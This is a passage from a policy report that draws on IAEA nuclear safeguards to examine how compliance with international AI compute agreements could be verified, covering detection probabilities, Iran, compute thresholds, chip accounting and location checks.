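The phrase "to the planned level" is the weak point, because the IAEA sets that level itself, in an internal document, and a modest target is easier to attain. For declared sites, the agency expresses the target as a probability of detecting a diversion within a certain time, so outsiders could at least understand it if they saw it. It has no equivalent measure for undeclared activities. The IAEA wrote in 2014 that state-level approaches would describe the necessary level of activity "in more general terms" and leave the specific activities to each annual plan.

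By 2022 the agency appeared to be moving towards setting targets for how often it searches. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, reports that IAEA presentations suggested targets based on how often staff carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, field activities such as complementary access. Such a target makes the evaluation's last two questions almost the same, because if the plan is to review satellite images four times a year, staff attain the target by doing four reviews. Yet four reviews could give a good chance of finding a secret plant in a small country with little industry and a very poor chance in a large industrial country.

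### Proposals for better targets

American government specialists have pressed for targets that measure more than activity, mainly in papers for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society. Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019) say in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* that the IAEA needs targets to define its goals, decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect, evaluate the results and account for its work to member states. They argue that targets can do this only if they are based on genuine metrics of effectiveness. They also expect clear targets to ease states' worries about unequal treatment.

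The probability of timely detection already serves as a metric for declared sites. Lockwood, Gazze and Goodman, in *The Role of Performance Targets in Safeguards*, concede that undeclared activities "cannot be quantified in the same way". They suggest a standard of "due diligence", based on how the agency finds and follows up signs of undeclared activity and whether it keeps its knowledge of the state's nuclear capabilities up to date. This standard could reveal that the agency had left leads unexamined for months, but not that a secret plant existed if the plant had produced no leads.

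Arno's own proposal is more detailed than a count of analyses. She uses several fictional states with different technical capabilities, some with an Additional Protocol and some without, to illustrate how the agency could choose the frequency, depth and focus of its searches and decide which leads to pursue first. This should direct effort to where a secret plant is most plausible, but the target still describes the search rather than its chance of success.

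The IAEA has also had difficulty with the numerical part. In 2014, it told its Board that state-level approaches would be built around attaining objectives. Four years later, its research and development plan, IAEA (2018), listed the ability to derive the intensity and frequency of verification from performance targets among the 15 capabilities it most wanted to acquire.

### Can anyone estimate the missing probability?

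Listner, Canty and colleagues at the German research centre in Jülich argue in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that the IAEA should at least try to estimate its chance of detecting undeclared sites. Without an estimate, they say, the agency cannot explain why it spends a given share of its budget on looking for these sites instead of inspecting declared ones.

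They represent a state's options as a network in which materials are points and processes are the lines between them. Experts grade each process for technical difficulty, time and cost, and software lists all the paths to weapons material in order of attractiveness. The model then treats the choice between violating and complying as a game. If a path is worth $d$ to the state when it succeeds, being caught costs $b$, and inspectors miss the violation with probability $\beta$, the state's expected payoff is

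$$d\beta - b(1-\beta)$$

If we set the payoff from compliance at zero and ignore false alarms, the state does better to comply whenever the detection probability, $1-\beta$, exceeds $d/(d+b)$, where $d$ is its gain from an undetected violation and $b$ is its loss from being caught. If the loss equals the gain, inspectors need a detection probability above 50%. If the loss is four times the gain, they need one above 20%. Inspectors could use this formula to set a detection target based on deterrence, but nobody can observe how much a government values a bomb.

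Estimating $\beta$ is the harder problem for undeclared sites. Listner and colleagues call this an unsolved task and offer four possible approaches as a starting point.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting undeclared sites is by analogy with declared ones. If a full set of measures gives a 90% chance of detection at declared sites, the estimate for undeclared sites is also 90% with a full set of measures, and 45% with half of them. The analogy is admittedly close to impossible to validate. It is also implausible, because the 90% comes from sampling a list of known items, and a search for a secret plant has no such list.

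Another approach uses Bayes' theorem, which shows how evidence should change the probability of an event. If $A$ is a secret reprocessing plant and $B$ is a piece of evidence, then

$$P(A|B) = \frac{P(B|A)\,P(A)}{P(B|A)\,P(A) + P(B|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}$$

Suppose a particular equipment purchase would come to light in 60% of states with a secret plant and 5% of states without one, and the IAEA raises an alarm when it puts the probability of a plant above 50%. If its initial estimate is 10%, discovering the purchase raises the estimate to 57% and triggers an alarm, so the detection probability is 60%. With an initial estimate of 1%, the same discovery raises it to only 11%, so the agency raises no alarm and the detection probability is zero. The detection probability therefore depends on an initial estimate for which there is no agreed source. Listner and colleagues note that equal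 treatment would require the same initial estimate for every state, which is hardly realistic.

The agency could also estimate its detection rate from past cases by dividing the number of violations it detected by the number of known violations. Roberts counts one detection in four cases, or 25%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. The true rate could also be lower, since the count leaves out violations that nobody has discovered.

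The last approach divides the agency's information work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating, and estimates the chance of an error at each stage. If each stage independently has a 10% chance of losing the relevant evidence, the chance of missing a violation is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The agency could use this method to find its weakest stage, but someone would still have to supply the five error rates. This approach looks the most useful of the four for a compute regime, because an agency could test parts of the process, such as by checking whether its analysts recognise known data centres in satellite images.

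### What "no indication" means

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement, and the wording depends on what it could check. If a state has a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, and the agency finds no sign of diversion, it concludes that declared material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has the protocol, and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities either, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. NTI says this conclusion rests on sufficiently high confidence that the state's declarations are both correct and complete. The agency first drew a broader conclusion in 1999 and reconsiders each one every year.

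Even when a state has the protocol, the agency reports only on declared material until it has finished evaluating whether there are undeclared activities. To draw the broader conclusion, it must also have carried out enough work, evaluated all relevant information and dealt with any anomalies. Without these conditions, the agency could report that it found no indication of a violation when it had never looked for one.

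Finding no evidence of a secret plant is more reassuring if the search was likely to find one. Suppose that, before the year's work, there is a 5% chance that a state has a secret plant, and that compliant states never arouse suspicion. If the IAEA's searches would find such a plant 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 0.5%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%. If they could not find it at all, the chance stays at 5%. In all three cases, the IAEA could truthfully report that it had found no indication of a secret plant.

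For undeclared activities, nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. The IAEA says that evaluating all the information about a state has, in a number of cases, led it to material and activities that the state should have declared. These discoveries show that the method can work, but not how often it does, because there is no count of the plants it missed. The agency claims to provide credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

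Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can reduce its checks on some declared material, such as spent fuel. If the conclusion is wrong, the agency will be checking the material a secret plant would need less closely. The annual review gives some protection, provided that the agency keeps searching for undeclared sites as hard as before.

### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's conclusions about a state depend on inspectors having access, which they lost in Iran. Before June 2025, they visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Even then, the agency could not account for everything in the country. On 12 June 2025, its Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared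 locations.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian text of the agency's 13 November 2026 report, describes what happened next. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that it would be unable to conclude that no material had been diverted unless Iran reported on the damaged facilities and their material and gave it access to verify them. A second war began on 28 February.

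The November report confirmed the warning, stating that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of the location and condition of material. It does not know the location or state of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the first figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory. If all 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

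The timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor is one month, but 17 months had passed by the date of the report. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium* reported that the IAEA had already called verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" in June. In terms of its effectiveness evaluation, the agency still has its objectives, but inspectors have not been able to carry out the activities, so they cannot attain the planned level of detection at the affected sites.

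None of this shows that Iran diverted nuclear material. Without access, the IAEA has no evidence for or against diversion, so it claims neither in its report. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) notes that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near the Isfahan enrichment plant. That may be right, but the agency has not verified it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in October that there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, which does little to establish where a few hundred kilograms of uranium are.

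Inspectors still have access to some sites in Iran, and they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* (2026) carries a joint statement in which the three countries say that Iran authorised every inspection scheduled at Bushehr that year. But good access to Bushehr cannot make up for the lack of access to the sites that held the enriched uranium. Inspectors also do not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to see it the next day, when the attacks began.

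The three governments argue that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal safeguards impracticable. The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* describes. The loss of access reduces the agency's knowledge regardless of who is to blame.

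If inspectors return, they can still measure whatever uranium Iran presents. A shortfall would be hard to interpret, since the missing material might be under rubble or in a secret store. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after 17 months could recount the chips, but they could not find out what the chips had computed in the meantime unless a reliable record had survived.

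## The amount of compute that should count as a serious violation

The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium because a state with that much might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors enforcing a compute rule would need a similar figure to decide whether 50 missing chips are a clerical error or an emergency. No agreement sets one, so any estimate has to start from proposals, arithmetic and laws written for other purposes.

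A legal threshold defines what developers may not do or must report, while a significant quantity defines how large a breach inspectors should be able to detect. Nuclear safeguards agreements forbid the diversion of any amount of material to weapons, and a compute agreement could likewise ban every training run above some size, with inspections planned around a larger amount.

### Thresholds in laws and proposals

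The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to decide which models carry extra duties, but neither bans a training run because of its size. Under Article 51 of the EU Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

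*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through hardware and finds that four set thresholds. These are the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "pause button" for large training runs; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023); and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

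| Law or proposal | Banned | Reported, licensed or monitored |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | – | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| California SB 53 | – | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP; post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Training above $10^{22}$ FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above $10^{25}$ FLOP | – |
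| *A Narrow Path* | Training above $10^{27}$ FLOP; speeds above $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | Training above $10^{25}$ FLOP; speeds above $10^{17}$ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above $10^{27}$ FLOP; speeds above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | Training above $10^{25}$ FLOP; speeds above $10^{18}$ FLOP/s |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes this uncertainty and defends $10^{24}$ FLOP as a precaution. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were a little behind the leading models, took four to five times as much compute. Even so, MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that $10^{24}$ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and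 data available before the agreement.

### What each unit leaves out

Total training FLOP is more closely related to what a model can do than the other possible units for a significant quantity, and developers can estimate it before they start. But it is difficult to decide which computation to count. After the main training run, developers improve a model through post-training, which often involves reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeeded. Much of the computation goes into producing these attempts, which looks from outside like answering users' questions.

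*Keep the Future Human* gives rules for counting compute in some of these cases. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare the data. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total also includes the large model's training. But no training total covers inference, the computation a finished model does when people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can get better answers by using more compute at that stage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expect substantial danger to come from post-training or inference on existing models.

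A limit on cluster speed, in FLOP/s, covers inference as well as training, but it doesn't restrict how long a cluster runs. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its peak, would need about eight years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, the total above which the plan bans runs. Under the limits in *Keep the Future Human*, the fastest permitted cluster could reach the same total in about 290 days.

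A speed limit also requires a definition of a cluster, because a developer might spread a run over several sites. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report notes that monitoring only large data centres gives cheaters a reason to do so. MIRI's draft agreement originally counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had a fast enough connection or worked together over a network. This already made a secret network of small sites illegal, but an operator whose site was discovered could deny that it belonged to one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) responds by adding a limit on the chips' total memory. It estimates, from a simulation that extrapolates beyond the scale of published experiments, that this would nearly double the cost of such a network and require five times as many sites.

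Al Ramiah and colleagues considered memory and network speed as triggers but thought them too complex and variable, though useful for secondary checks. MIRI's revision suggests that a simple rule with one clear threshold is easier to evade, since an evader has only one number to stay below.

The number of chips a state holds is the easiest unit to check. But 1,000 missing chips matter much more if they have been missing for a year than if they disappeared yesterday, and a count doesn't measure how the chips that are present are used.

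A chip-day is one H100-equivalent running for a day, and the unit works for all three kinds of violation. Inspectors could count the days that chips were missing, that a declared site had no reliable record of its workload, or that an undeclared site had been running. They could also add up small losses at many sites, which matters if a developer can spread a run across them. A significant quantity in chip-days, alongside a legal threshold in FLOP, therefore seems best, although it requires an assumption about how efficiently the violator uses the chips.

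*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the closest precedent, assumes that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. That is 3.65 to 36.5 million chip-days, or roughly $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP on H100s. The paper uses these figures to estimate the cost of inspections, not to establish which models are dangerous.

### From FLOP to chip-days

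To convert a threshold of $C$ FLOP into chip-days, we divide it by the work one chip does in a day:

$$Q = \frac{C}{u \times P \times 86{,}400}$$

A chip with a peak speed of $P$ FLOP/s that achieves a fraction $u$ of that peak does $86{,}400 \, uP$ FLOP a day, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 running at 40% of a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s therefore does about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP a day. At that rate, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, and one of $10^{24}$ FLOP about 29,000.

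| H100s in use | Time to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 290 days |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years |

MIRI gives 730 days, rather than five years, for 16 H100s to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. This implies that each chip sustains about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which is the H100's full peak in the 16-bit number format that the table assumes. The chip's peak is about twice as high in a less precise 8-bit format, so a run at half of that peak would match MIRI's figure. A violator who trains in 8 bits can thus get two and a half times as much compute from the same missing chips. Cautious inspectors would plan for the faster rate, which reduces the quantity for $10^{26}$ FLOP to about 1.2 million chip-days.

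Newer chips shorten the times further. A site with 100,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 12 days instead of 29. A regime that counted physical chips would therefore become weaker with every hardware generation. Counting in H100-equivalents would keep the significant quantity the same, but the regime would have to rate each new chip model before operators installed it.

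### How soon inspectors would need to know

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on the time a state needs to turn diverted material into bomb parts. For compute, the equivalent is the time from the start of the violation to the end of the forbidden run. This time depends on how many chips the violator uses, so a single goal for all sites would make little sense.

Suppose inspectors visit every $T$ days, always notice a violation, and need $R$ days to confirm it and get other governments to act. In the worst case, a prohibited training run begins just after a visit, so $T + R$ has to be shorter than the run. With 10,000 H100s, a run takes 290 days to reach a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. If the response takes 60 days, inspectors can leave up to 230 days between visits. With 100,000 H100s, the run takes 29 days, and even monthly visits with an instant response could come too late.

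With a threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP, periodic visits would be enough only at small sites. A site with 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 29 days, and one with 10,000 in three. At larger sites, inspectors could respond in time only if they were permanently on site or had instruments that reported continuously. These times apply mainly to misuse, where the chips are already installed and connected. A state that diverts chips must first move them and build somewhere to run them, which gives inspectors extra time.

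A state could also divert chips slowly. Plutonium diverted at a steady rate accumulates at a steady rate, but every diverted chip keeps computing, so total computation grows roughly with the square of time. If a state removed 100 H100s a week and put each batch to work at once, it would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in the ninth week, with 900 chips missing, and $10^{26}$ FLOP in the 91st week, with 9,100 missing. An annual chip count would come far too late for the smaller run but in time for the larger one.

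Late detection is also worse for AI models than for plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can try to recover stolen plutonium, but a violator can copy a finished model. MIRI warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists, and mainly for this reason prefers limits on training to limits on capabilities.

### Why the quantity shrinks

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. A training run just below a fixed threshold will therefore produce a more capable model each year. The significant quantity has to fall over time if it is meant to represent a fixed level of danger.

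Estimates of how fast it should fall differ greatly, as two from December 2025 show. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They modelled a system's capability as

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training FLOP}) + b$$

where $k$ measures how much extra compute helps and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Llama models, each trained by the same method at several sizes, gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to $k$. The first two Llama families gave factors of 5 and 4, while the third gave 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

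MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, its author identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold each year by the median of these lines, and 60-fold by a weighted average. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

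The next table applies these rates for two years to a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. At the start, a violator with 10,000 H100s needs 290 days to reach that threshold. The table also includes a threefold annual fall, which MIRI cites from a 2024 study of models up to 2023, and a tenfold annual fall, which is the best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

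| Annual fall in compute needed | Estimate | Equivalent threshold after two years | H100s needed for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2024 study | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 1,100 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 280 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 100 |
| 20× | MIRI, expectation | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 25 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 3 |

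After two years, inspectors would be looking for a few hundred chips at the sixfold rate, or about three servers at the rate MIRI expects. Koopmanschap and Barten think undeclared sites become hard to find at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is far more than either amount. They conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of a regime most likely to fail first as the threshold falls.

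Inspectors would also have to check more of the declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Suppose all of them were declared H100s and a state wanted to complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP run within a year. It would have to divert about 7,900 chips, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing if they checked 5,900 at random, according to the sampling formula used for nuclear containers. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the state would need only 220 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 210,000 for the same chance of noticing. After two years of twentyfold annual progress, they would have to check 2.2 million.

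### Which rate a regime should plan for

The disagreement is partly about data. Epoch AI, whose own 80% range is 2 to 50, points out that companies often keep their training compute secret, that benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, and that public data on post-training are too sparse to show a trend. Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

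*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares four lower estimates, which run from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains it could measure came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That switch helps large training runs far more than small ones. If later improvements also favor large runs, a violator with a few dozen chips would gain less from them than the table suggests. But according to Epoch AI, the experiments behind this finding used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, so applying it to thresholds of $10^{24}$ FLOP requires a long extrapolation.

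Through distillation, a violator who trains on the output of an existing strong model can reach a similar level with much less compute, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that existed before the agreement. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. Their estimate is therefore a better guide for stopping anyone from building something new, while MIRI's higher figures are more relevant for preventing others from copying a capability that somebody already has.

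An agreement could restrict research to slow the fall in the compute needed for a given AI capability, as MIRI's proposal would, but such a restriction would be hard to verify with a compute threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around $10^{21}$ FLOP. That is a tenth of the lowest proposed threshold. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes more compute, so inspectors might notice the later stages of the research.

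For planning, it seems reasonable to take as a central assumption that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, and to check whether the regime would still work if it fell twentyfold. With a ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP, matching the capability of a run at that limit would take $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP after two years at the sixfold rate, which is still above MIRI's monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$. At the twentyfold rate it would take $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is below the threshold, so a developer could legally carry out the run without telling anyone.

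### Is compute too poor a proxy?

If the compute needed for a given capability can fall 36-fold in two years, or 400-fold, critics may reasonably question using it to measure danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that training compute does not track every risk and is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), specialists generally agreed that regulators should use several types of threshold but were divided on what role training compute should play.

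Defenders of thresholds usually reply that a threshold only selects which models to examine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models and trigger further scrutiny, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes regulators using them to find models of potential concern. This is a good defence of the EU and Californian laws, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and in Europe the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it.

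The reply does not work for a ban. Under MIRI's draft, a training run of $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless, and nobody examines the model first. A ban needs the separate argument that developers learn what a model can do only after training it. That argument is strong if one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, and much weaker if the harm would be limited and reversible.

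A compute threshold can serve as a significant quantity even though it is a proxy. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg for plutonium also depends on a judgement about the violator's skill. That figure has lasted for decades, but a compute figure could be out of date before an agreement enters into force, which MIRI expects to take one or two years. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on a procedure for changing the figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should lower the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute.

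The EU's experience suggests that revisions will be slow and their direction disputed. The Commission can change the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. To examine only the most advanced models, regulators would have to raise such a threshold as training runs grow, but to catch a fixed level of capability, they would have to lower it.

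## Counting chips and detecting their diversion

To find out whether nuclear material is missing from a site, inspectors draw up a material balance, an account of what has entered and left since the last full check:

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{removals} - \text{closing stock}$$

If every figure were exact, any result other than zero would mean that someone had taken material without recording it. In a large plant that dissolves and mixes plutonium, no figure is exact, because staff have to weigh and sample the material, each measurement has a small error, and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters.

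These errors grow with the amount that passes through the plant. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% probability of a false alarm, they cannot raise the alarm until about 132 kg seems to be missing. They would have a 90% chance of raising it only if the state had taken about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. The problem hardly arises in a store of sealed cans, because inspectors can count them.

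### A balance for chips

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sends away 5,000, and inspectors count 114,200 at the end:

$$100{,}000 + 20{,}000 - 5{,}000 - 114{,}200 = 800$$

Chips are separate objects, like the cans, so an honest site with perfect records would have no chips unaccounted for. If the 800 missing chips are H100s and disappeared just after the previous count, they could have done about $10^{25}$ FLOP since then. That is ten times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement, but a tenth of a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

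The records may still be wrong. A delivery may be sitting unopened in a warehouse, or a clerk may have entered a server with eight chips as one item. Repairs are another likely cause. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI) in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, the site in the example would replace roughly 500 chips a year. If staff logged the new chips as receipts but forgot to log the broken ones as removals, the site would have about 500 fewer chips than its records show, even if none had been diverted.

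A balance of zero can also be misleading, because an operator who ships out 800 good chips and puts 800 dummies in the racks will pass any count. Inspectors therefore have to compare serial numbers as well as totals. If 800 registered chips are absent and 300 unregistered ones are present, a count shows only a shortfall of 500, while comparing serial numbers reveals both the missing chips and the unregistered ones.

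### From the factory to the scrapheap

The natural place to start such a list is the factory, because few firms make advanced chips and each chip already carries a unique identifier. Chips are harder to track after that, since they may pass from the designer to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and then the customer. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald think it would be infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip. They suggest tracing a random sample, but rate even that as having low effectiveness because smugglers can forge documents. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore.

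The US government has no running inventory of the chips its companies have exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips went to a customer over the years, but not how many the customer still has. For a better model, Avellar and Grunewald point to a scheme that required approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Commerce Department abolished that scheme in a rule that took effect on 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

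With a registry, inspectors could visit a site and check a random sample of serial numbers. A 2026 criminal case shows how an operator might deceive them. US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that some $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas carrying manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection.

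An inspector who reads only the stickers cannot detect such a fraud, however large the sample. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, though this takes more time. Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, because the operator could replace the camera feed with an AI-generated one. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

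Avellar and Grunewald also propose that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that is already in China is unlikely to arrive in time. They expect such requests to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace, but whether they are right depends on how small a diversion inspectors want to catch. In the example, inspectors would have to request about 330 of the 115,000 listed chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 800 missing chips, compared with roughly 500 routine replacements. If 8,000 chips were missing, 33 requests would be enough.

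A registry also has to cover disposal. An operator can bring any balance to zero by writing off working chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see either the dead chip or the manufacturer's receipt for its return. They could also compare removals with the normal failure rate. The 5,000 removals in the example are about ten times the expected number of failures, so the operator would have to explain most of them, perhaps by showing that it had sold older chips to another registered site.

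### Locating a chip by the delay of its answer

Inspectors can also check where a chip is without visiting it. A landmark server, whose location the inspectors know, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the server measures how long the answer took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, and this one has to go both ways. The delay therefore sets an upper limit on the distance:

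$$\text{distance in km} \leq 100 \times \text{round-trip time in milliseconds}$$

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away. It cannot be in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes much of China. It could also be in a Malaysian data centre with a slow connection. Because only a fast response is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, the landmark servers have to be close to the data centres.

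*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. An operator can easily make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but making it look closer is harder. Internet traffic usually takes detours, so if inspectors convert typical delays into distances, an operator with a faster private line can mislead them. Inspectors can avoid this by relying only on the physical limit on signal speed. Some radio links and newer fibres carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip delay instead of 100. The 5-millisecond answer would still rule out China.

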